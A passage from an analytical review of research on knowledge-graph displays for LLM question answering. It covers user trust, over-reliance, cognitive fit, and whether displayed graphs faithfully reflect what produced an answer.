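The people with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at a query before running it. Some found the query graph confusing because they didn't know what its variables meant, and one would have preferred not to see it. The more sceptical among them relied on the entity-relation table or the model's explanation in the chat. Another participant expected LinkQ to be right because he had used language models a lot and trusted them. A query graph can hardly have misled someone who didn't look at it, so at least some of the over-trust must have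 had another cause.

Participants preferred the plain table of results to the results graph. None of them used the graph as their main view, although a few thought it would look good in a presentation. Li and colleagues blame two other displays, a flow chart of the system's steps and a drawing of a query. So the study provides almost no evidence on whether a drawing of retrieved facts, like KnowNet's or TRACE's, makes people believe wrong answers.

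### When a plausible structure replaces a check

The experts' behaviour suggests how the graph could mislead people. Someone who knows how knowledge graphs work reads the question and forms an idea of what the query should look like. When the drawing matches that idea, they conclude that the query is right, and therefore that the answer is too, without checking the result itself.

The first of these conclusions is often reasonable. A query with the wrong structure will usually return a wrong answer, so checking the structure removes one source of error. But it leaves others, and the 2024 demonstration produced two of them.

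In the first, participants asked which genres most often win Best Picture, but the model used the identifier for Best Director. A query has the same structure with either award, but participants noticed the mistake in the entity-relation table, which gave the award's name, and corrected it with the model's help. This is good evidence that a display can help people catch an error when it shows the part that is wrong.

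In the second case, they asked for the world's ten tallest mountains and got mountains in the United States. The query was valid, and the likely cause was a confusion between feet and metres. If a program compares the numbers without their units, Denali at 20,310 feet ranks above Everest at 8,849 metres. A query graph linking "mountain" to "height" would look sensible. But the model's written summary included a warning about the units, and anyone who read the list of results could see it was absurd.

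A reader's agreement with the model is also an imperfect check, because both start from the wording of the question and neither may know how the graph's builders recorded the facts. For example, DBpedia has two relations for genre. A reader who would have chosen the same one as the model would approve its query for science fiction authors, even though that query found far fewer authors than the reference query did.

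The state diagram would have to work differently, because it gives the reader no structure to compare with their own. One participant said, "I felt like I was seeing the steps the LLM went through". The diagram shows only that the system searched the graph and wrote a query, but seeing these steps could reassure someone that the system did them well.

Li and colleagues write only that the added transparency "may have" led to overconfidence and that the state diagram was "likely" the main cause. Their explanation is a reasonable reading of what participants said and did, but they didn't design an experiment to test it.

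### Similar behaviour without a graph

Other research finds that people often check too little when something looks clear or well reasoned. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts rarely verified its output unless a problem was visible, even though several said they didn't fully trust it. The clarity of the charts was one of the two main factors behind their trust. The study used data charts, not knowledge graphs, and relied on interviews and ratings to explain why people trusted them.

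A controlled experiment with text gives a more mixed picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation:

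| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only weakly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which improved calibration. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 100 wrong answers in each group.

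Another of their results fits the idea of substitution better. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, although only half of the study's answers were right. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged the answer correct 36% of the time, and their judgments were more accurate. Participants may therefore have relied on a persuasive account of how the model reached an answer instead of checking the answer. But they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

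### Did the displays cause the over-trust?

The LinkQ study had no group that used the system without its displays, so the people who accepted wrong answers might have accepted as many, or more, from a plain chat window. Participants also had all five displays and the model's written summaries in the same sessions, which makes their effects hard to separate. Li and colleagues mention plausible text summaries as one reason people believed wrong answers. Lee and colleagues saw similar behaviour in people who had only a chat window and plain tables.

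People may also have been trusting the knowledge graph itself, regardless of how LinkQ displayed it. Several sceptical participants said they believed LinkQ because its answers came from stored data. One would "never trust" the same answer from ChatGPT. In 2024, the data scientists also said their confidence came from knowing the source of the displayed information. Such trust can be misplaced, because a bad query can return true facts that answer a different question. But if people trust the source, a sentence such as "this answer comes from Wikidata" might have the same effect as a drawing of the graph.

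The session design could have influenced the results in either direction. The warnings should have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. But participants also knew nobody would grade them, so they had less reason to look for errors than someone preparing a real security report. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged them to come up with explanations. The remark about the *Gladiator* sequel sounds like a guess, and in ordinary use the same person might have looked it up instead.

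Some of the trust was also deserved. On the 120 test questions, a person who accepted every answer from LinkQ would have been right about 78% of the time, allowing for the three attempts. That person would have been right less often in the user study, which deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. Li and colleagues' accuracy test can't show that participants were right to prefer LinkQ to ChatGPT, because it didn't include a model answering directly from memory.

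A study of ordinary databases includes the comparison that LinkQ lacks. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) gave 26 people faulty queries to repair in SQL, the usual language for databases made of tables. Sometimes they had only the query and its results, and sometimes they also had a drawing of the query, a step-by-step explanation or a chatbot. They repaired 60% of the queries when they had the drawing and 55% when they had no aid. The differences among the four conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.82), although 12 of the 26 participants said the drawing helped them identify errors.

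This result gives little support to either side. The drawing didn't clearly help, and it didn't make people worse at repairs. But every query in the study was faulty and the participants' task was to fix it, so the study couldn't test whether the drawing leads people to accept a faulty query. The researchers also counted a task as unaided if the participant ignored the drawing, which weakens the comparison because participants chose when to use it. Wang and colleagues compared a reasoning graph with text and found that the graph improved calibration on verbal puzzles and worsened it on visual ones.

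LinkQ's 14 participants also came from only two organisations, and Li and colleagues describe them as highly educated and inquisitive. The researchers warn that everyday users might behave differently and might not make the effort to open sources. If so, over-trust could be more common outside the study. It could also take another form, since a query graph's structure can't reassure people who don't know how to read it. The sessions were too short to show whether users become more careful after a system has misled them a few times.

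### What LinkQ's developers recommend

Li and colleagues don't suggest removing the displays. They offer four preliminary guidelines for systems that combine language models with knowledge graphs:

- Let the user and the model build a query together over several steps.
- Match the displays to the user's expertise, and include views that challenge the answer.
- Make queries easier to correct, for example with ready-made prompts and a way to highlight the part that is wrong.
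- Use different methods of querying and explaining for different types of question.

The second guideline addresses over-trust most directly. LinkQ's displays mostly explain what the system did, and Li and colleagues think future displays should also give people reasons to doubt it. They suggest marking uncertainty more prominently than their caution icons did, and showing other ways to interpret the question. One participant wanted to see every entry called "Poseidon" that the model had to choose from. When a query returns nothing, the system could show similar data from the graph. In the Chrome case, the participant might have realized from a list of near matches that the query had failed and that the browser did have flaws.

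These ideas have drawbacks. The two cybersecurity experts who tried LinkQ on BRON wanted to compare several versions of a query, but this comparison would be of little use to someone who never reads queries. People may also learn to ignore a more prominent warning, as the study's participants sometimes disregarded the icons and the researchers' advice.

Palod and colleagues ran the closest test of a view that challenges the answer, in which one group read arguments on both sides. That group accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% in the group with no explanation, and it also accepted more right answers. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only kind of explanation that improved both figures, but in their data a summary of the model's reasoning also improved both, by smaller margins. A reduction of seven points in a group of 25 is encouraging but uncertain, and it came from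 written arguments about exam problems. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether an alternative query or a list of rejected entries would have a similar effect on people using LinkQ.

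## The view that the effect depends on the task and the reader

Some researchers think a graph helps when its structure matches that of the problem and the reader knows how to use it, and that otherwise it may do nothing or cause harm. There is a hint of this in the LinkQ study, where mainly the participants experienced with knowledge graphs paid attention to the query graph. Advocates and sceptics, by contrast, mostly write as though showing a graph had the same effect on everybody.

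The main test of this view is the Graphionale experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 204 people solved puzzles with either a graph or a text to help them. Graphionale maps a language model's argument rather than facts from a knowledge graph, although most of its nodes are written as triples. The experiment is still relevant because it compares a graph with a text of the same content, includes wrong answers and measures how often people followed them. Neither the LinkQ study nor the evaluations of KnowNet, XGraphRAG and TRACE did all three.

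### How a diagram can save work

In their classic paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two descriptions informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. Two such descriptions are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a paragraph can therefore contain the same information but require very different amounts of work from the reader.

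The triples about Bob show why. To find out from a list who is interested in a work by Leonardo, the reader looks for the triple that mentions Leonardo, notes the name "Mona Lisa", and then searches the list again for other triples with that name. In a node-link diagram, the Mona Lisa appears once, and both links connect to it.

With four triples this saves almost no searching, but the savings grow quickly. In a geometry problem that Larkin and Simon analyse, there are 48 items to search. Finding a particular item in a list means checking about half of them, or 24. A typical inference needs about ten items, so it takes around 240 checks. In the diagram the same ten items lie in one or two places, so the inference takes only 24 to 48 checks. Readers can also see some things in a diagram that they would have to work out from a written description, such as where the curves cross on a supply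 and demand chart.

According to Larkin and Simon, a diagram helps only if it groups the information that the reader needs to use together, and the reader knows what to do with it. Anyone can see the pieces on a chessboard, but a strong player also sees an open file, a column of empty squares that matters for the attack. Physics students who haven't learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless.

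The argument rests on counting steps in formal models of problem solving, not on tests with people. It also concerns people solving a problem themselves, which may be different from checking someone else's solution.

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, applied a similar idea to the choice between graphs and tables. If a display doesn't emphasize the kind of information a task requires, people have to convert what it shows mentally, and the extra effort should make them slower and less accurate. Bačić and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, measured that effort in 68 people and confirmed only part of the theory. A good fit reduced effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected people's speed but not their accuracy. They also note that the literature on cognitive fit, more than 50 papers by then, contains unsupported and contradictory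 findings.

### How Wang and colleagues designed the graph

Wang and colleagues started with ten people from their own institution who used language models every day. Each person worked on two common-sense questions, first with a written rationale and then with a rough graph of it, and sketched improvements.

Participants complained most that the graph contained too many words. One said, "I still had to read a lot of text." Others couldn't tell what the lines meant, or got tired of dragging a large diagram around the screen. Several wanted the graph to follow the way they would decide, by ruling out the obviously bad options and comparing the rest. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five nodes in each.

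The finished tool reflects these requests. In a puzzle about when somebody could have gone to the park, a node might read "5am–6am | walking toward | Statue of Liberty". Hovering over the node shows the full sentence. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection, and readers can fold away branches they don't need.

GPT-5.4 writes the argument as a map, and the program then turns that map into both a graph and a text. To produce flawed examples, the team had the model argue for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two coders checked 180 arguments, 120 for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. In half of the 60, the model drew a bad conclusion from valid evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles. In 43% it used false or invented evidence, especially in visual puzzles, and in 17% it left out something essential. Of the 120 arguments for right answers, 8% included a claim about a subtle feature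 of a picture that nobody could reliably check by looking.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited Americans online and randomly assigned them to either the graph or the text, and to either verbal or visual puzzles. The four groups had 46 to 57 members each.

In the hard verbal puzzles, people worked out the order of seven objects from a set of clues or followed seven objects through a series of swaps. In the visual ones, they chose the missing panel that completed a pattern in a grid of shapes. Each participant did 15 puzzles, five easy and ten hard. They gave their own answer, read the model's rationale and then gave a final answer. The rationale supported the right answer in ten puzzles and a wrong one in the other five (one easy, four hard). Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

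The text contained the full wording of every node, with headings and bullet points to make it look like an ordinary chatbot reply. People with the graph saw a short version of each node unless they hovered over it. The content was the same, but the graph differed from the text in several ways, including compressed wording, colours and folding branches, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

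The table gives the results for the graph minus those for the text, in percentage points.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −16.5 |

The exact figures are statistically significant. Wang and colleagues do not list the three marked "about" among the significant differences, but these figures follow from the interaction between format and type of puzzle. Because of how the researchers coded the groups, the gap between the verbal and visual effects is four times the interaction. For over-trust, the interaction is −0.064, so the gap is 25.6 points. If the verbal effect was −14.4, the visual effect must have been about +11.2. The same method works for error correction, where both effects are known. The interaction there is 0.090, which gives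 a gap of 36 points, exactly the distance from −23.3 to +12.7.

The graph helped people resist wrong answers on verbal puzzles. The benefit was larger on hard questions, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues found no reliable benefit on easy questions, but this was a weak test because each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale.

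The overall gain was small. Over 15 verbal puzzles, an average person with the graph followed about 0.7 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.3 more right ones, a net gain of roughly half a sound decision. If the system had been wrong on only one of the 15 puzzles and people had behaved the same way, appropriate trust would have fallen by about 1.5 points. This fall is uncertain because the estimated rise in under-trust may be due to chance, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the system making many mistakes.

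The harm was much larger on visual puzzles. Across 15 puzzles, a person with the graph rejected almost two more right answers than a person with the text, and finished with about three fewer correct answers.

### Did the graph make bad reasoning look credible?

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the visual results. The first is that the graph suits the task poorly. The argument map turns shapes into statements, so the reader has to keep both the picture and the map in mind and translate between them. The second is that the graph gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking and made flawed reasoning seem more credible than it was.

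Some of the evidence suggests a false sense of understanding. People spent on average 28.2 seconds on a visual puzzle with the graph and 36.7 with the text, yet they rated the graph as more helpful. But they followed right reasoning much less often with the graph. If the graph had made the model's reasoning more credible, they should have followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Over-trust did rise by about 11 points, as the credibility explanation predicts, but the rise wasn't significant. Because two-thirds of the rationales supported right answers, the rejection of right reasoning accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in appropriate trust.

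The error-correction figure supports the same conclusion. When the model was wrong, people found the right answer 23 percentage points less often with the graph. They followed the model in about 11 of those points. In the other 12 or so, they chose a different wrong answer, so they can't have found the model's argument very convincing.

Perhaps many people couldn't use the graph and fell back on their own judgment. Wang and colleagues count under-trust whenever someone's final answer disagrees with a correct rationale, whether that person considered the argument and rejected it or never managed to follow it. Giving up early would also explain the shorter times. This explanation fits less well with the high ratings, unless people enjoyed seeing a pattern broken into parts even when it didn't help them reach the answer.

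The participants' first answers could help to settle this by showing whether the graph misled people who started with the right answer or just failed to correct people who started with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues collected the first answers, but their four measures use only the final ones, and they don't report how accurate each group was at the start.

The poor-fit explanation does better, though some details don't fit it either. According to *Decision making with visualizations* (2018), a mismatch between display and task uses up working memory and should make people slower and less accurate. On visual puzzles, people with the graph were less accurate but faster. On verbal puzzles, where the graph supposedly fitted the task, it should have saved effort, but participants rated it as more demanding than the text and took about as long with it. Maybe the graph helped there because it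 made people work through the steps, which is almost the opposite of what Larkin and Simon had in mind.

### Is the difference really between words and pictures?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also found that explanations work better on verbal tasks, though their experiments didn't use argument maps. They gave students either logic questions from the American law school admission test or visual puzzles like those in the Graphionale study. Each student answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six.

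On the logic questions, students who saw a language model's written explanation accepted 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. On the visual puzzles, the explanation produced no significant gain over the answer alone, and students who saw it corrected 16.2% of wrong answers.

Text can fail on visual puzzles too, perhaps at least partly because shapes are hard to put into words. Participants in the Graphionale study asked for highlighting on the images, and Wang and colleagues recommend that kind of explanation. Cohen and colleagues tried one version, a heat map over the puzzle showing which areas had most influenced the AI, and it didn't significantly help either. A heat map shows where the AI was sensitive to changes but not which rule it found, so a better overlay might still work.

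Cohen and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the type of task. ChatGPT-5 produced the written explanations for the logic questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced those for the visual puzzles. The groups were also small, with 20 students in each.

The Graphionale experiment used one model throughout, but its verbal and visual puzzles differed in more than their format. The flawed verbal arguments mostly drew bad conclusions from true clues. A map of the argument should help readers find this kind of error, because the faulty step is a link they can examine. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) likewise reports that people located a faulty step more often with an interactive graph than with plain text. The flawed visual arguments more often contained false claims about the picture, which readers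 may miss when they examine the links, because every link after a false claim can be sound.

The graph may therefore have helped people notice bad inferences but not bad evidence, whether the puzzle was verbal or visual. Wang and colleagues don't break down their results by type of flaw, so this is a guess. It also wouldn't explain why people who saw the graph rejected so many right answers on visual puzzles.

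### Liking the display and deciding well

On both types of puzzle, people preferred the format that served them worse. On verbal puzzles, the graph group gave lower ratings than the text group for satisfaction, usability and how much they had learned, by between 0.7 and 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. On visual puzzles, the graph group gave higher ratings for satisfaction, engagement and helpfulness, by between 0.7 and 1.0 points. The graph was rated as more demanding for both types of puzzle. Wang and colleagues compared nine ratings for each type. One significant difference in 18 comparisons could easily be due to chance, but they found eight.

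The survey asked people how much they agreed that they trusted the AI's rationale "to provide reliable decision assistance", and the researchers list no significant difference for either type of puzzle. They nevertheless write that the verbal graph made the AI seem less trustworthy by exposing its errors, a claim supported by written comments. Almost 23% of people with the verbal graph linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI reasoned correctly, compared with about 6% of those with the visual graph. One wrote that after catching a mistake, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". Since both percentages come from people who used a graph, they can't show that a graph lowers trust more than text does.

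The visual puzzles are a clearer warning for designers. People got about three fewer answers right out of 15 with the graph, yet a company that tested it there with a satisfaction survey would have adopted it. People with the graph also rated its main design features as helpful, with averages of 5.4 to 5.7 out of seven, and these averages include the people who worked on visual puzzles.

Cohen and colleagues also found that confidence and accuracy can change separately. They showed 27 students an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the answer, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further.

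Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found a similar split with a graph of data instead of arguments. They showed 66 people a book recommendation with three explanations: a graph, a short text and a chart of influential features. In the graph, a link joined two books if the same people had read both. More participants ranked the graph first than either alternative, but participants scored higher on understanding with the text.

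That result is weaker than it looks, because the text stated that the new book was similar to ones people had read, and one of the three items in the test of understanding was whether similarity was the reason. The graph showed shared readers, and people had to interpret what that meant. The two explanations weren't informationally equivalent, in Larkin and Simon's terms, so we can't tell from the study whether the layout or the content made the difference.

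### Readers who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a personality trait, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Wang and colleagues measured it with four survey items, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and checked whether the graph's effect on people depended on their score.

Wang and colleagues split the participants at the middle score on verbal puzzles. The graph reduced over-trust by 19.5 points in the higher half, while the lower half showed no reliable difference between graph and text. They conclude that the graph helps only people willing to put in the effort.

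An analysis of the full range of scores across both types of puzzle was less favourable to the graph. People with a higher need for cognition showed a larger fall in over-trust with the graph, but also a larger rise in under-trust. By the same calculation as before, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with a further 14-point fall in over-trust and a further 7-point rise in under-trust. With five wrong answers and ten right ones, this means following 0.7 fewer wrong answers and rejecting 0.7 more right ones. The two cancel out, which is why need for cognition made no significant difference to the graph's effect on appropriate trust. On average, the graph seems to have made these readers more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, without making them better at telling them apart.

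Other research on the trait is mixed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a low need for cognition among the reasons people rely too much on language models, citing a 2021 study of decisions about food. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on loan applications with several kinds of explanation, none of them a graph. They found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with a high and a low need for cognition.

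Cau and Spano point out that earlier studies mostly found differences when people had to open the explanation themselves or decide before seeing the AI's advice. In two studies of music recommendations, for instance, the trait mattered when users had to ask for an explanation but not when the explanation was always visible. The Graphionale experiment required everyone to answer before seeing the AI's advice, so it may have revealed a difference that would not appear in an ordinary chat window, which shows the answer and graph together.

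People with more expertise don't reliably understand graphs better than text either. In Delarue and colleagues' study, people who knew recommender systems well understood the text significantly better than the graph. The study found no such difference among novices, but it included only 11. In earlier interviews with 12 people, the same researchers noticed that novices tended to ignore the graph's links and look for authors and genres they recognized.

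### What carries over to knowledge graphs

The idea of fit is useful for knowledge graphs, though nobody has tested it on them in this way. A designer can ask in advance whether the display puts together what the reader must compare. For "the brother of the man who discovered gravity", a drawn path does this, because each link starts where the last one ended. For the ten tallest mountains, the reader has to compare heights, which is much easier in a sorted list than in a network with the numbers scattered across it. That may be one reason LinkQ's participants preferred the plain table of results. Asking beforehand also guards against explaining every failure afterwards as a poor fit. Wang and colleagues expected the graph to help less on visual puzzles, but they didn't predict that it would do harm.

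The benefit on hard verbal puzzles could plausibly extend to answers that combine several facts. For the claim about oat bran and cholesterol, a reader who sees the two triples side by side may notice that containing a substance does not mean containing enough of it to help. But Graphionale showed the inference as a link that readers could question. A plain graph of retrieved facts omits that link, so readers have to work out the inference themselves before they can find a fault in it.

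There is less reason to expect the benefit when the fact itself is false, because a reader can check a step in a logic puzzle against the question but has to look elsewhere to check a retrieved fact. The closest parallel in the Graphionale study is its labels for shades. The prompts told the model to describe shades by number, such as "grayscale 87", and a person looking at the puzzle could see a grey shape but could not tell whether the number was right.

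## Does the graph on screen show what produced the answer?

Checking a graph carefully does little good if the graph played no part in producing the answer. Trust based on a graph is justified only if the graph is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the answer, and if its facts are true.

A graph can show true facts that played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a system draws the triple "the Mona Lisa | was created by | Leonardo da Vinci" beside its answer. The triple is true, but the model learned the same fact in training and might have given the same answer without it. An answer from a database does follow from its triples, but those triples can be false. Readers can check whether a fact is true by opening its source, but they have no similar way to check whether the graph produced the answer, because it would look the same either way.

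### Three places where an answer can fail

Lee and colleagues, who built VArify for the food graph FoodAtlas, distinguish three kinds of failure. The prose can differ from the retrieved facts, the system can retrieve the wrong facts, or the graph itself can be wrong. They illustrate the last two with an invented food scientist who asks what patients with heart disease should eat.

The system finds no helpful foods and, to her surprise, links pineapple to heart disease. In the graph, pineapple contains ozone, and ozone has a positive correlation with pulmonary heart disease. The source she opens describes pineapple "treated with ozone". The program that extracted facts from papers had recorded the treatment as an ingredient.

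She then learns that the system found nothing helpful because it had matched "heart disease" in her question to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower illness. VArify's search compares the spelling of names and takes the closest match, however poor. When she chooses the broader entry "heart diseases" instead, the system finds foods connected to it through curcumin and ellagic acid.

The warning about pineapple depended on both mistakes. The false triple connected pineapple to ozone, and the bad match led the search to an illness that the graph connects to ozone. The graph on screen accurately showed what the system had retrieved, but it could still lead a trusting reader to give up pineapple.

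The scenario is invented, but food scientists who tried VArify came across the same bad match. They also found a triple stating that blueberries contain curcumin, taken from a paper in which researchers had injected the curcumin. One participant noticed that an answer mentioned honey although the graph didn't, and guessed that the model had added it from its own knowledge. The statement about honey may well have been right, but the graph didn't support it.

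### Answers from the model's memory

The honey in the answer was noticeable because it was missing from the graph. When the answer and the graph happen to agree, it is much harder to notice that the model didn't use the graph. Experimenters can check whether it did by changing the facts in the graph and asking the same question again.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 answers questions about rare neuromuscular diseases from a knowledge graph that the team built from medical papers and guidelines. The team planted 15 false statements in the evidence, five for each of three pairs of diseases. Twelve answers remained correct, one mixed the false statement with correct knowledge, and two repeated the false statement. One of those two advised against corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are the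 standard treatment.

Ahmed and colleagues count the 12 correct answers as a success. They would be good for the patient, but they are failures of faithfulness, because the correct statement must have come from somewhere other than the altered evidence. This undermines the team's claim that a clinician can trace any statement in an answer to the graph facts that informed it, even if the statement has no citation. Only 37% of the statements had one.

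Citations don't settle this question either. The team had GPT-4.1 compare 200 cited claims with the abstracts of the papers they cited. It classified 53% of the claims as following directly from the abstract, 1% as contradicting it, and 46% as related to its topic but not stated in it. The paper's headline figure of 99% support includes that 46%. Some of the full papers may support the claims, but a reader who checked only the abstract would often be unable to confirm them.

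*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, September 2026) replaced the whole graph. It gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions based on Wikidata, each with triples that belonged to a different question. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures how closely their words match the right answer. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. A reader would often have seen a correct answer beside an unrelated graph.

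When a stricter prompt told the models to answer only from the facts provided, they mostly declined to answer with the wrong graph, and F1 fell to 0.005 as a result. Declining is the right response to irrelevant evidence, so a designer who wants faithful displays has reason to use such an instruction. Canedo couldn't measure how much the instruction hurts performance when the graph is correct, because the two prompts produced answers in different formats and the scoring program was sensitive to format.

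The same experiment illustrates why accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer but replaced all the surrounding ones with unrelated material. Accuracy hardly changed, while the share of cited triples that matched the supplied facts fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. A matching citation shows that the fact was in the prompt, but the model may not have used it.

A test of structures other than knowledge graphs suggests how often a model can cite one thing but base its answer on another. In *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote out intermediate steps, such as a marking scheme or a trace of a computer program, before answering. In every task, the steps fully determined the correct answer. The researchers then edited a step and asked for the answer again.

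On three of the four sets of tasks, the share of consistent cases fell by around 18 to 23 percentage points when the researchers also required the answer to follow the edit. The largest model's prediction of a program's output matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched both the original trace and the edited one only 16% of the time, perhaps because a model that is good at code can work out the result directly from the program. These tests did not involve a knowledge graph, and newer models may do better. But the gap largely disappeared when the model passed the steps to a separate program that computed the answer, much as a database computes the answer to a SPARQL query.

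### When a graph changes the answer

Supplying a fact to a model may make no difference if the model already learned it in training. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 wrote the graph queries for all four models, which then answered multiple-choice questions with or without the query results.

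One set of questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and was paired with PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph. Another set used drugs, diseases and symptoms invented for the study, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. A mixed test contained 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones.

| Questions | Accuracy without the graph, across the four models | Accuracy with the graph |
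|---|---|---|
| MedQA, public graph | 71.3–92.7% | 72.7–92.0% |
| Invented facts | 21.3–23.3% | 98.7–100% |
| Mixed test, textbook facts | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed test, invented facts | 22.5–32.5% | 100% |

On MedQA, these queries changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points, and a simpler retrieval method changed none by more than 3.4 points. On the invented facts, the models went from guessing among four options to scoring almost perfectly. In the mixed test, the graph added 68 to 78 points on invented facts and nothing on textbook facts.

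Models can sometimes answer correctly about facts that postdate their training. The researchers also asked about 13 drugs that American regulators approved in 2026. Without a graph, the models chose the right drug about 84% of the time, apparently by using clues in the names. For instance, a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic. The models consistently failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint of the rare blood cancer it treats.

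A designer can use these results to guess when a displayed graph contributed to the answer. The graph probably supplied the answer to a question about a company's private records, but the model might have answered a question about a common drug the same way without it. Equal accuracy with and without the graph doesn't prove that the model didn't use it, because the model could have drawn on both the triple and its training data.

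The claim that graphs help "only" with knowledge from outside training is too strong. GPT-4.1-nano got almost 29% of the MedQA questions wrong without help, so it didn't know everything it needed. PrimeKG may have lacked the deciding facts, or the model may have been unable to apply them to a patient. Canedo's questions concerned public facts from Wikidata, which the models had almost certainly met in training. Yet when the models could use the correct graph as well as their own knowledge, F1 roughly doubled, from 0.299 to 0.627, so they evidently couldn't recall all of those facts unaided. The instructions differed somewhat between the two conditions, but the gain is large.

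Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also work for the company that makes the graph database used in the study, and their advice to use graphs for private data suits its business. They measured the model's accuracy. A graph that doesn't improve accuracy might still help a reader check the answer, as long as the reader understands that the graph is a check.

### A record of the answer or a check on it

Some graphs record how a system computed its answer. Others come from a program that looks for facts that support or contradict an answer the model has already written. KnowNet's labels come from this kind of check.

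Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, describe a tool that uses a knowledge graph purely as an outside check. It helps developers find mistakes in a medical model's reasoning, and works in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini answers 530 exam questions about diagnosis and lists the steps that led from the symptoms to a disease.
2. VeriLLMed matches the names in those steps to entries in iBKH, a biomedical knowledge graph.
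3. It finds the shortest paths in the graph from the symptoms in the question to the correct diagnosis, and a language model discards the paths that don't suit the case.
4. It compares the model's steps with these reference paths.

The comparison reveals three types of error. In a missing error, the model left out something that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the one it chose. In a relation error, it connected two things that no path in the graph connects. In a branch error, it moved from a finding that could have led to the correct diagnosis to one that couldn't.

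One developer used VeriLLMed to investigate missing errors and noticed that the model often treated fever as a sign of infection when it had another cause. The developer added examples of non-infectious illness to the prompt. Eight of these wrong answers became right, and overall accuracy on 530 questions rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. That is about 15 more right answers, so the eight account for only about half of the rise. The examples may have helped with other questions too, or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next.

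VeriLLMed compares the model's own account of its reasoning with reference paths from the graph. Those paths played no part in producing the diagnosis, and the experiments by Somov and colleagues give reason not to assume that such accounts are faithful. VeriLLMed can therefore show that the stated reasoning disagrees with the graph, but not what caused the answer.

The error may also be in the graph. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that missing or outdated relations can affect the results. For example, if the graph lacks a valid connection, VeriLLMed will mark a sound step as an error. VeriLLMed also needs the correct diagnosis in advance, which a developer testing a model has but a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't.

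The advantage of an outside check over a record is that it can contradict the answer. If an answer was based on "pineapple contains ozone", a faithful record would show that triple and nothing to contradict it, whereas a separate, better graph might show that it is wrong. But a match in a separate graph doesn't show whether the model had a good reason for its answer. A reader who mistakes the check for a record may believe the model reasoned from evidence when it only guessed correctly.

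### Provenance as a polynomial

When a SPARQL query retrieves the results, the database can keep an exact record of how it reached each one. This record, called how-provenance, is usually a polynomial. Grahne and Thomo (2020), in *Provenance for Regular Path Queries*, credit the underlying algebra to Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen.

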